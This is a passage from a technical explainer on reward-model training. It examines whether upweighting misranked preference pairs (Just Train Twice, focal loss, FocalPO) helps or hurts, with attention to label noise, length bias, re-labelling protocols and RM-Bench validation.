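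To test this, they tuned models of three sizes on the same dataset, adding pairs from easiest to hardest, and estimated when performance peaked.

| Qwen2.5 model | Share of pairs at peak performance |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 64% |
| 7 billion parameters | 71% |
| 14 billion parameters | 81% |

The smallest model did best without the hardest 36% of pairs, and the largest did best without the hardest 19%. Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the size of the model, so many of the pairs that hurt the smallest model were probably labeled correctly.

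Bad labels may also harm larger models less. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's data after flipping labels at random. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average margin of an 86-million-parameter model, while halving that of a 2-billion-parameter model required flipping about 33%. So some of the extra pairs that the larger Qwen models could use may still have been mislabelled.

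The flipping test also has a weakness, because it reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of the dataset all at once. If the models agreed with more than 60% of the held-out labels, that 40% included pairs they had ranked correctly. The test is good evidence that most of the hardest 40% were not mislabelled, but most of the hardest 5 or 10% could still have been.

### What the hard pairs look like

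The examples that Gao and colleagues published suggest that mislabelled pairs are concentrated among the most difficult ones. In the easiest examples, a short, correct answer beats a childish one full of giggling and bouncing.

The examples near the 60% mark have correct labels but require skills that a small model may lack, such as adding an 8-digit number to a 15-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. Upweighting such pairs would emphasise correct labels, but a model that can't add the numbers would have to fit those labels some other way.

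At least two of the three labels in the hardest examples look wrong. One prompt asks for punctuation in a short travel headline. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the chosen response also adds a paragraph about the scenery. Another prompt asks a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets. The rejected response is "Yes." The chosen response is excited chatter about passports that never picks an option.

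Nine examples can't establish how common each kind is, but the last two show that the model can be confidently wrong even when the preferred answer isn't short. In the easy examples, the labels favor short answers over chatty ones. A model that has learned this will misrank a pair whose label favors the chatty answer, and upweighting that pair would teach the final model to pad its answers.

The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference from Wang, Zheng and colleagues' results. They studied noisy labels from crowd workers, whereas the flipping test used a curated dataset with fewer errors to fix. On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues also tried a different correction, flipping labels that a separate reward model identified as wrong. Flipping these labels improved two language models only slightly, while dropping the hardest half of the pairs helped much more.

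### Did the filter remove useful pairs?

Filtering by difficulty also made the tuned models favour longer responses, a preference Gao and colleagues attribute to a possible bias in the data. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled figure adjusts for response length.

| Model | Training pairs | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All | 12.5% | 15.1% |
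| Mistral-7B | Easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | All | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Easiest half | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Filtering raised Mistral's win rate by 16.4 points, or 12.0 after adjusting for length. It raised Llama's by 9.8 points, or 6.7 adjusted. The adjustment removes roughly 30% of the improvement for each model.

The filter may have removed sound pairs in which the shorter response was the recorded choice. If the scoring models favoured longer responses, these pairs would have had high losses, and the filter would have dropped the counterexamples that two-stage upweighting is meant to emphasise.

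However, the length measurements don't support this explanation. The difference in length between chosen and rejected responses didn't change significantly with difficulty, and if anything, hard pairs tended to have longer responses. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an average could hide a useful minority of short chosen responses.

There is better evidence that the filter removed useful maths examples. Mistral scored 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, before preference tuning. It scored 30.4% after training on all the pairs, 28.6% after training on the easiest 60%, and 14.5% after training on the easiest half.

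Formatting caused some of the loss, because the filtered model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. Even so, adding another tenth of the data nearly doubled the score, so those harder pairs clearly helped. The other three models lost much less, about 1 to 6 points compared with training on all the pairs.

### When judges disagree

Neither flipping nor filtering deals well with disputed pairs, which have no correct label to restore. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 disagreements each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that errors in a response, such as invented facts, contributed to only a minority of them.

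| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which annotators truly disagreed | 39% | 24% |
| Disagreements that involved an error in a response | 14% | 24% |
| The same, as a share of all pairs | about 5% | about 6% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved style or an unclear prompt, and 20% of those in MultiPref involved a choice between two ways of refusing a request.

The last row of the table leaves out errors that every annotator missed and includes cases where annotators saw the same error but disagreed about how much it mattered, so it isn't an estimate of wrong labels. The researchers also had to infer the reasons for each disagreement, and a plausible reason doesn't prove that the annotator had a real preference.

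An experiment by Wu shows that people can easily defend a choice they didn't make. Fifty online participants chose the response they preferred from each of several pairs in Anthropic's data. In 200 trials, Wu used the next page to present the response they had rejected as the one they had picked, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants noticed the swap only 9% of the time.

The other 91% may still have had a preference. In 34.5% of the trials, the explanation still described the response the participant had originally picked. In 21%, it drew on the swapped response, and most of the other explanations were too vague to match to either. But the participants' own choices agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

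*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that several responses to the same prompt can be acceptable. In either case, a careful second judge may find no error to correct.

Pairs without a clear winner are common enough to make up much of an error set. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair and had to prefer one response unless they considered both invalid. The researchers discarded 10% of the tasks because the annotators' answers were too far apart, and another 22% of the samples because the answers averaged out to no preference. Roughly 30% of the tasks therefore had no clear winner.

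A dataset with one annotator per pair would keep these pairs, each with a label that another annotator might easily reverse. Suppose they make up 30% of the data and a reward model's rankings match half of their labels. The model would then misrank the other half, or 15% of the data. If it misranks 25% of the data overall, these pairs would make up more than half of the misranked set. This is a rough guide, because datasets differ and a model's rankings usually match somewhat more than half of the labels it was trained on.

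Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models' margins were about as far from zero on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. Picking out disputed pairs by their small margins worked slightly worse than guessing. A strongly negative margin may therefore mean only that the pair's single annotator had a minority preference.

Upweighting can turn a minority taste into the model's general preference. Suppose that for some kind of question, 70% of annotators prefer a detailed answer to a brief one, and the identification model also ranks the detailed answer higher. By the earlier calculation, the limit on λ is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With λ = 3, the final model would rank the brief answer first, even though none of the labels was a mistake. A majority vote among several annotators reduces this risk, because the recorded label then usually reflects the more common taste.

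### Bad labels can strengthen the length bias

Wrong labels may also make a reward model rely more on length. Wu measured this by flipping some of the labels in Anthropic's data at random before training. The accuracy figures below come from held-out pairs with their original labels.

| Labels flipped | Correlation between length and score | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | none |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.9 points |
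| 20% | 0.22 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.29 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0.15 | 17.4 points |

Wu says the correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.39, but these numbers come from two different measures. The 0.39 is for the model trained with half the labels flipped, and it is a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores. On the measure used in the table, that model's correlation falls back to 0.15 because its scores are bunched near zero.

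When half of the labels are flipped at random, they carry no information about whether longer responses are better. The rank correlation of 0.39 must therefore have another source, perhaps the effect of text length on the output of an almost untrained network. The same effect could explain part of the increase between 0% and 30%.

If bad labels do strengthen the length bias, mislabelled pairs and shortcut failures can together explain a large error set. Mislabelled pairs enter the set directly. They also weaken what the model learns about content, so it relies more on length and misranks more of the correctly labelled pairs in which the shorter response was preferred.

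The effect of bad labels may also depend on which pairs have them. In separate experiments, Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins and the 30% with the highest. Flipping the lowest-margin pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed the smaller model's preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the highest-margin pairs.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments. Wu describes the lowest-margin pairs as ambiguous, which suggests that their margins were near zero. But Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that models learned almost nothing from such pairs, so flipping them should have done little harm. If the lowest-margin pairs instead had negative margins, the results conflict even more, because flipping such pairs improved the models in two other studies.

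## What happens when a model is trained harder on the pairs it gets wrong?

The result depends on why the first model got the pairs wrong. Giving its errors extra weight helped when that model could rely only on a shortcut and most labels were correct. It made almost no difference to a reward model trained on curated text data, and it made language models tuned with DPO worse. No published study seems to have run Just Train Twice on a reward model, so this evidence comes from closely related methods.

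### A first model that can't see the image

The closest test involves reward models that score answers to questions about pictures. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that these models were almost as accurate without the pictures. On three datasets, models trained and tested on the text alone were 85.4%, 99.5% and 85.5% accurate, compared with 87.1%, 100% and 87.0% for models that also had the pictures. But the patterns they had learned were specific to each dataset. The models with pictures averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two.

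To correct this, they trained two reward models side by side, one with images and one without. They multiplied the full model's loss on each pair by a weight that compares the two models' losses:

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + full model's loss)

Learning from Failure weights examples in much the same way. Here, however, the first model has to rely on text shortcuts because it has no access to the image. The formula gives these weights:

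| Text-only model's margin | Full model's margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | +2 | 0.94 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.50 |
| +2 | +2 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −2 | 0.06 |

The second row offers some protection against bad labels. Once the full model also disagrees with a wrong label, the pair gets no more weight than one that both models rank correctly. JTT would still give it a weight of λ.

Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the original dataset fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Li and colleagues also split the pairs from other datasets by whether the text-only model ranked them correctly. The ordinary model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Reweighting narrowed this gap in all six combinations of training and test data.

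The reweighted models were also better at choosing the best of 64 answers, on all three benchmarks and with all three training sets. In one case, selection by the ordinary reward model lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of visual question answering, from 43.4 to 39.9, while selection by the reweighted model raised it to 44.5.

Two of the three datasets probably have few wrong labels, because researchers made the rejected answers in one by inserting false details into good answers, and people made the other by correcting errors in a model's answers. Ordinary preference data has no such safeguard. It also has no single input that can be removed so that a model has only the shortcut to rely on. The nearest equivalent might be a model that reads the two responses without the prompt, but that model could still recognise many factual errors.

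### Side effects of weighting against length

Weights that counter a shortcut can also make a model worse at what it gets right, as happened when Wang, Donoway and Murfet weighted pairs by length alone. The table compares accuracy under those length-based weights with accuracy under their benchmark-based weights. Each figure comes from a single training run. In Hard pairs, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

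| Weights | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Benchmark-based | 74.0% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only weights were harsher than JTT's because some were negative, which led to swapped labels. The researchers tried only one strength, and a gentler version might have done better.

Even the benchmark-based weights had uneven effects. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat and from 21.4% to 35.2% in maths, but barely changed in code (29.1% to 29.4%). A model that can't distinguish working programs from broken ones probably gains little from ignoring their length.

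Accuracy fell most on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. When the helpful answer was more elaborate than the refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer beat a refusal less than half its length. Their method had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27 and swapped the labels on 27% of them. Resetting the weights to 1 recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on Hard pairs.

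JTT doesn't swap labels, but it reduces the relative weight of every pair the first model ranks correctly, including pairs in which the longer response was preferred for a good reason.

### Focal loss on a reward model

Focal loss, which comes from image recognition, emphasises errors without a separate first stage. If *p* is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice, the loss on a pair becomes

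−(1 − *p*)^γ · log *p*

Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary loss. Setting γ = 1 multiplies that loss by 0.12 at a margin of +2 and by 0.88 at a margin of −2.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tried focal loss on a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 80,000 curated pairs. The model scored 93.6 on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 93.8 with the ordinary loss. Focal loss was 0.4 points better on difficult chat and 0.4 points better on reasoning, but 1.5 points worse on ordinary chat. None of the six other losses they tried beat the ordinary one overall.

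These differences are too small to show that focal loss helps or hurts, especially since some training prompts may have overlapped with the benchmark. The scores are broken down by topic, not by shortcut, so a change in length bias could have gone unnoticed. *AdaJudge* (2026) also uses a focal loss, but combines it with a weight for how strongly the chosen response was preferred and a new way of reading the model's internal state, so its overall results can't be credited to the focal term.

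Focal loss should be less dangerous than two-stage upweighting when labels are noisy. Suppose again that 75% of labels favour the better response for some kind of pair, and that the final model is flexible. If the model gives the better response a probability *s* of winning, its expected focal loss with γ = 1 is

−0.75(1 − *s*) log *s* − 0.25 *s* log(1 − *s*)

The expected focal loss is lowest at *s* ≈ 0.65, a margin of +0.62. Ordinary training gives a margin of +1.10, and two-stage upweighting with λ = 5 gives −0.51 if the first model ranked these pairs correctly. Focal loss therefore shrinks the margin but doesn't reverse it.

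Focal weights change with the model's current predictions. If the model began to favour the worse response, the correctly labelled pairs would become misranked and gain weight, which would counteract the shift. JTT's error set is fixed, so its weights would not adjust in this way.

### Weighting in both directions with DPO

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested two modifications of DPO. One used the focal factor (1 − *p*)^γ with γ = 1, which emphasises misranked pairs. The other used *p*^γ with γ = 0.05, which reduces their influence. The table gives the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin, calculated from the formulas.

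| Margin | Plain DPO | (1 − *p*)^1 | *p*^0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.119 | 0.028 | 0.118 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0.466 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.999 | 0.708 |
| −6 | 0.998 | 1.010 | 0.517 |

The factor that emphasises errors raises the ratio of the push at −2 to the push at +2 from 7.4 to 36, almost the same as the 37 that λ = 5 produces. It does so mainly by shrinking the push from pairs the model already ranks correctly.

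Giving misranked pairs more weight produced worse results than plain DPO, while giving them less weight produced better results. Reducing their weight raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 48.2% to 54.7%, and its unadjusted win rate from 47.5% to 49.8%. Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose less, from 20.6% to 22.5%.

This is the most direct evidence against upweighting errors, but the two versions differ greatly in strength. The factor (1 − *p*) changes the balance between pairs about fivefold, while *p*^0.05 lowers the ratio only from 7.4 to 6.0, so a milder emphasis on errors might have done less harm.

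Liu, Yu and colleagues describe their preferred version as focusing on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, with the strongest push near a margin of zero. But under their formula, the push is strongest at a margin of about −2.2. Moderately misranked pairs still have more influence than correctly ranked ones, and the main change is that confident errors count for less. The experiment supports limiting the influence of confident errors more than it supports ignoring all errors.

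The factor *p*^γ also resembles the one that Learning from Failure uses to make its first model *more* reliant on shortcuts. There is no sign that the model here became more reliant on length, since the improvement was larger after adjusting for length. The labels came from GPT-4 and a reward model, so the extreme errors may have included many pairs that those models mislabeled. The result also agrees with the finding that dropping the hardest pairs improved DPO.

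### Why DPO rarely corrects inherited rankings

DPO may also have particular difficulty with misranked pairs. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that a range of public tuned models were more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one for less than 60% of the pairs in common preference datasets.

They traced the problem to the reference model, the untuned copy that DPO uses for comparison. Suppose the reference model is *e*^*c* times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. Let *d* be the logarithm of how many times likelier the *tuned* model is to write the chosen response. The DPO margin is then

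*m* = β(*d* + *c*)

where β is a setting that controls how closely the tuned model stays to the reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so *d* = −*c* and the margin is zero. For the tuned model to favour the chosen response, *d* has to be positive, which requires a margin above β*c*.

With β = 0.1 and *c* = 20, the margin has to exceed 2, which means the loss has to fall from 0.693 to below 0.127. At a margin of 1, the loss has already fallen to 0.313, but the tuned model is still about 22,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. A *c* of 20 is not extreme, because small differences in probability multiply over hundreds of words.

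In practice, training usually ends too soon to correct most misrankings. Chen and colleagues tuned three models on Anthropic's data. In the main example, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the inherited misrankings when validation loss was lowest. The loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

A separate reward model doesn't have this problem. Its margin has no reference term, so *c* is effectively zero and the model ranks any pair with a loss below 0.693 correctly. Extra weight may still fail to correct a pair if other pairs contradict it or its content is too difficult, but the weight doesn't first have to overcome an inherited preference.

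The misranked pairs are probably different too. Every added word lowers a response's total probability, so a language model tends to assign higher probability to shorter responses. Its inherited misrankings should therefore include many pairs in which the longer response was chosen. Chen and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. Zephyr, a tuned model, ranked only 42% of pairs correctly by total probability but 54% after adjusting for length. Reward models trained on similar data usually favor longer responses instead.

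*FocalPO* cites Chen and colleagues' result as motivation, but its weights depend on the DPO margin, not on which response the model is more likely to write. In the example above, a margin of 1 gives *p* = 0.73, so FocalPO treats the pair as correctly ranked. The inherited misrankings therefore don't directly explain why FocalPO works. Bad labels or pairs beyond the model's ability are at least as plausible an explanation.

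### Wrong groups and wrong labels

Worst-group training requires known groups instead of using errors as a guide. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies it to DPO using artificial data in which each group has its own preferences. This gave a clearly lower validation loss on the worst group than plain DPO or weighting that only corrected for group size. But these groups disagree about what is better, whereas a shortcut creates groups that share one standard of quality.

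Ye, Zheng and Zhang note that labels for shortcut features are often hard to get for preference data. Length is an exception, so worst-group training on long and short winners would be easy to try. Any mislabeled pairs within each group would still be a problem.

Group DRO can lose most of its benefit when the groups are inaccurate. In image and text classification, *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) reports that group DRO always clearly beat ordinary training on the worst group when the groups were accurate, but did only about as well when they were imperfect. With imperfect groups, the paper's own method was 5 to 37 points better than group DRO, though still worse than with accurate groups. The set of pairs a model misranks is a rough guess at group membership, so upweighting those pairs has the same weakness.

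Wrong labels do more damage than wrong groups because they can make upweighting far worse than ordinary training, as happened in experiments by Oh and colleagues. To avoid this, Oh and colleagues select examples the first model is uncertain about instead of those it gets wrong. Stromberg and colleagues use the labels of similar examples to fix wrong labels before the correction stage. Both remedies depend on the model's internal representation being good enough to identify the wrong labels.

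These experiments flipped labels at random and often used large weights, so they exaggerate what a λ of 2 or 3 would do to a reward model. But preference labels are often as noisy as the labels in those tests, and their errors are harder to correct from similar examples because two short answers may look alike even though only one is right.

### What developers do with contradicted labels

Some reward model developers do nearly the opposite of upweighting. Liu, Zeng and colleagues wanted to add safety data from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with refusals and helpful answers. They left out the ordinary prompts because an earlier version of their reward model already ranked most of those pairs correctly. Training on all the adversarial pairs reduced the model's general accuracy more than it improved safety.

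They solved this by keeping only the adversarial pairs that the earlier model had ranked correctly, which is equivalent to giving the misranked ones a weight of zero in the two-stage scheme. Safety scores improved, and general accuracy barely changed. The test doesn't show whether the discarded pairs were mislabelled, too difficult or a poor match for the rest of the data.

Cohere was less drastic with Command A. It moved the contradicted pairs to the first training stage, where they still had some influence, and trained on the cleaner data last.

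Developers can also create counterexamples whose labels they have more reason to trust. The Skywork collection includes about 8,500 pairs from OffsetBias, in which the rejected responses are well written but contain deliberate errors. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated that giving these pairs extra weight would, on average, reduce the model's reliance on style in four of the five areas they measured.

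REFORM (2025) generates new responses that the reward model misjudges and adds them to the training data, instead of reweighting old mistakes. This can expose failures that are absent from the existing pairs, but it helps only if the method correctly identifies which of the new responses is worse.

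## How can useful misranked pairs be told from bad labels?

A negative margin doesn't show whether the model or the label is wrong, and a vote among ten reward models doesn't help if they all rely on the same shortcut. In many cases, new judges can decide whether the label is correct, and rewriting the responses to equal length can show whether length caused the model's error.

### Re-labelling a sample

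Developers can draw a few hundred pairs at random from the error set and mix in a similar number that the model ranked correctly. Several judges then compare the responses in each pair, in random order and without seeing the recorded label or the model's scores. Including correctly ranked pairs keeps judges from suspecting every label. It also lets developers estimate label accuracy across the whole dataset, which determines how large λ can safely be.

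With five judges, a reasonable rule is to call a label upheld if at least four agree with it, reversed if at least four disagree, and split otherwise. The table shows the chance of each result for a sound label, assuming judges err independently.

| Accuracy of each judge | Upheld | Split | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 82% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 75% | 63% | 35% | 1.6% |

Judges rarely reverse a sound label, but they split on many. Disputed pairs can also end up outside the split group, because when people are evenly divided over a pair, five judges still vote 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 about 38% of the time. Using nine judges and requiring at least seven to agree cuts this to 18%.

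However, judges don't always make independent errors. If they overrate long answers, as the reward model may, they will reverse some correct labels that favour the shorter response, even when the judges agree with each other.

### Rewriting the responses to equal length

A developer can test whether length caused an error by rewriting the two responses to the same length and scoring them again with the identification model. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a public reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat.

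| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct (superposition) | 4.48 |
| Wrong (entanglement), same length | 4.47 |
| Wrong (entanglement), longer | 4.66 |

The correct answer has a margin of −0.18 against the longer wrong answer. The margin is +0.01 when the two are the same length, so the extra words explain the misranking. But a margin of only +0.01 suggests that the model barely distinguishes the right concept from the wrong one. Upweighting such a pair could reduce the model's preference for longer answers without teaching it any physics.

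Shortening a long response may remove the content that made it better, and expanding a short one may introduce errors. It is safer to shorten the long response in one test and expand the short one in another, and to count a pair only if the margin turns positive in both. Paraphrasing both responses at their original lengths shows how much rewriting alone moves the margin.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, used a similar two-way test. A language model proposed features that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They added each feature to the lower-scoring response, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and scored both again. In their best result, adding the feature raised the score for 65% of explanations and removing it lowered the score for 59%, but both edits worked for only 48%. Across all the methods and reward models they compared, both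 edits worked for 19 to 48% of explanations.

Some of these failures came from poor explanations rather than poor rewrites. Still, an edit that moves the score at random would pass a one-way test half the time and a two-way test about a quarter of the time. A single sign change is therefore weak evidence about a pair, though the rate over hundreds of pairs is informative.

### What to do with each kind of pair

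Suppose judges re-label 200 pairs from the error set of a model that favours longer responses. These figures are invented:

| Recorded choice | Upheld | Reversed | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter response (bias-conflicting) | 52 | 44 | 34 |
| Longer response (bias-aligned) | 14 | 30 | 26 |

JTT would upweight all 200. That puts extra weight on 66 labels that the judges upheld and 74 that they reversed, so on balance it would push the final model in the wrong direction. The results suggest a different treatment for each group:

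| Recorded choice | Upheld | Reversed | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter response | Upweight if the margin turns positive at equal length; otherwise leave alone | Flip the label | Treat as a tie |
| Longer response | Leave alone | Flip the label | Treat as a tie |

If a pair's label is upheld on review but the model still misranks the pair when its responses are equal in length, the label is sound, but the pair may be too difficult for the model, or the model may be relying on another shortcut. An upheld label is also sound when the longer response was chosen, but upweighting that pair would encourage the model to favour length. For a reward model that penalises length, this concern applies instead to pairs in which the shorter response was chosen, because upweighting them would reinforce the penalty.

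Reversed pairs also need a check at equal length before anyone flips their labels. If the margin turns positive, length may have misled both the model and the judges, so a new group of judges should compare the equal-length versions.

The sample gives the proportions in the error set, but it doesn't show which of the thousands of pairs that nobody re-labelled are sound. Labelling 25,000 pairs five times each would take 125,000 judgments. The equal-length test takes less human work because a language model can do the rewriting. Suppose the test turns the margin positive for 36 of the 52 upheld pairs in the top row, 10 of the 44 reversed ones and 14 of the 34 split ones.

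Judges upheld 54% (52 of 96) of all the short winners on which they reached a clear verdict, and 78% (36 of 46) of those that passed the test. The sample is large enough to show that 78% is better than chance, but showing the same for 54% would take roughly 1,300 sampled pairs. Developers could run the test on the whole error set and upweight only the short winners that pass, or send only those to judges.

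### Choosing T and λ

Choosing the stopping point T and the upweight factor λ doesn't require group labels on the training data.

Developers can compare stopping points in one training run by saving the first model at several stages, such as after 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the first epoch, and computing margins at each one. The re-labelled sample also covers correctly ranked pairs, so developers can reuse the same judgments to estimate the share of sound short winners in each error set. They have to correct this estimate because the sample over-represents pairs from the original error set.

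Sensible values of λ to try are 1.5, 2 and 3, with λ = 1 as the baseline. Trying these values at the two best stopping points requires training seven final models, including the baseline. Developers then measure each model's accuracy on two groups of validation pairs, those where the shorter response is better and those where the longer one is, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on its weaker group.

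The validation labels need to be cleaner than the training labels. With 25% of labels wrong, as estimated for Anthropic's data, even a perfect model would appear about 25 points less accurate when the shorter response was chosen. Tuning for the weaker group on such labels would favor a model that overcorrects. With 400 re-labelled pairs per group, the standard error on an accuracy of 70% is about 2.3 points, so small differences between the seven models could be due to chance.

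### RM-Bench as a validation set

RM-Bench already has groups and checked labels. Its 1,327 prompts cover maths (529), safety (441), code (228) and chat (129). For chat, GPT-4o wrote both the correct answers and versions with factual errors, and people checked them. For maths and code, Liu, Yao and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o answers to each question, used known answers or unit tests to identify the correct ones, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. The safety prompts include harmful requests that should be refused and harmless ones that sound dangerous but should be answered.

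The three styles of response give nine comparisons per prompt, three in each split:

| Split | More elaborate response | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct one | Accuracy when style helps |
| Normal | Neither | Accuracy when style gives no clue |
| Hard | The incorrect one | Accuracy when style misleads |

In 2024, the model with the highest average scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Newer models do far better. A Skywork reward model trained on tens of millions of curated pairs scores 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5%, according to Wang, Donoway and Murfet.

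Which weighting method looks best depends on the summary score. In Wang, Donoway and Murfet's single-run comparison, the weights based only on length had the highest Hard accuracy but cut Easy accuracy nearly in half. Ordinary training had the highest average across the three splits, and the benchmark-based weights had the highest score when taking the lower of Easy and Hard accuracy. Of these scores, the lower of Easy and Hard is the closest to worst-group accuracy, and Normal accuracy is a useful check that the model hasn't become worse at judging content.

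A model tuned to RM-Bench could improve on it while relying more on flattery or jargon, because the benchmark varies only length and formatting. Its length differences are also unusual. In chat, correct answers average 40 tokens in the concise version and 351 in the detailed plain-text one, compared with 503 and 628 in code. A λ that suits the chat prompts may be wrong for ordinary preference pairs.

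Evidence that higher scores lead to better chatbots is also weak. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained with them and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and performance on maths, code and safety tasks. With so few models, the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Developers can limit overfitting by tuning on half of the prompts and reporting results on the other half. They should split the data by prompt because the nine comparisons for each prompt reuse the same six responses. A second benchmark not used for tuning would be an even better test.

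### A swap test for preference pairs

Even if upweighting misranked pairs improves Hard accuracy, the first model's errors may provide no useful information beyond response length. Developers can check this by adapting JTT's swap test to upweight random pairs in which the shorter response was chosen. If these pairs improve Hard accuracy as much as the misranked ones do, the scheme only balances length, which can be done more simply without a first model.

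Random replacements can overlap heavily with the originals. In the earlier example, a model that ranked half the pairs by content and half by length misranked 28,750 of the 40,000 short winners. A random draw from all short winners would be mostly misranked pairs, so the test would show little.

A sharper version compares two sets of equal size, such as 10,000 misranked short winners and 10,000 that the first model ranked correctly, matched by topic and difference in length. Each set gets the same λ in a separate training run, and each result has a different meaning:

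- If the misranked set works better, the model's errors contain useful information beyond length.
- If the sets work equally well, length balancing would do the same job.
- If the correctly ranked set works better, bad labels or excessive difficulty probably outweigh any benefit from choosing the model's errors.

The last result is quite possible. In the same example, all the correctly ranked short winners are labelled correctly, while 17,500 of the 28,750 misranked ones (61%) are mislabelled.

 

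Results also vary by chance between training runs. Hard accuracy in Wang, Donoway and Murfet's reweighted runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With that much variation, five runs per set can reliably detect only differences of about three points or more.

### Weighting pairs by their measured effect

*Patterning in Practice* estimates what extra weight on a misranked pair would do, without determining why the model misranks it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet first trained Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 Skywork pairs in the ordinary way. They then made 400 versions of the trained model by adding random noise to further training steps while keeping each version close to the original.

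For these versions, they compared the losses on individual training pairs with the losses on RM-Bench's three splits. If versions with a lower loss on a pair also tend to have a lower Hard loss, extra weight on that pair should reduce the Hard loss. The estimate is a covariance across the versions:

effect of a pair on a split = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative effect means that extra weight on the pair should lower the split's loss. The researchers targeted a higher Easy loss and lower Normal and Hard losses, then solved for the smallest set of weight changes that should produce them. They aimed for a higher Easy loss because a model that relies less on style loses an advantage on that split.

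Retraining with these weights raised Hard accuracy by 14 points and lowered Easy accuracy by a similar amount. The estimate is strictly valid only for small changes in weight, but these changes were large enough to make 5.3% of the weights negative, which swapped those pairs' labels. The estimate's success here is an experimental finding that the theory doesn't guarantee.

A negative weight doesn't mean a label is wrong. The drop in accuracy on harmless requests came from 2,112 pairs of long answers and short refusals, nearly all from WildGuard, a safety dataset. Their prompts were harmless, so the labels were probably right. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.56 for other pairs with similarly lopsided lengths, so length explains only about 60% of the reduction in their weight.

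A more detailed target, with separate losses for five kinds of prompt, largely avoided this failure. Easy accuracy on these harmless requests fell by 1.7 points instead of 44.1. But the drop on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points, and the share of swapped labels rose to 18.1%. The more detailed target also used a stronger adjustment, so it isn't clear that fitting RM-Bench more closely caused the larger drop. RewardBench 2 isn't a fully independent test, because the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings.

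An appendix compares the paper's weights with ones based only on length, which serves a similar purpose to the swap test. The researchers made each length-based weight fall in proportion to how many more words the chosen response had, left pairs with extreme length differences unchanged, and matched the scale to that of their own weights. That scale was far too strong, so the comparison doesn't rule out a milder length correction.

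Estimating the effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, and each new target requires another full training run. Reusing the weights spreads that compute over more training runs, but they transferred poorly to a different model family, raising Hard accuracy by only 2.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B. The two-stage scheme needs only one extra training run and a pass over the data to compute margins.

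### Training on ties

Disputed pairs have no correct label to upweight or restore, but they may still help reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in surface features, and choosing each recorded winner at random with equal probability.

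If a tie has margin *m*, its average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ [log σ(*m*) + log σ(−*m*)]

This loss is lowest when the margin *m* is 0. If the two responses differ only in length, the model can reach that margin only by giving length no weight. Unlike upweighting short winners, training on ties can't make the model favour short answers, because the gradient vanishes once the margin is zero.

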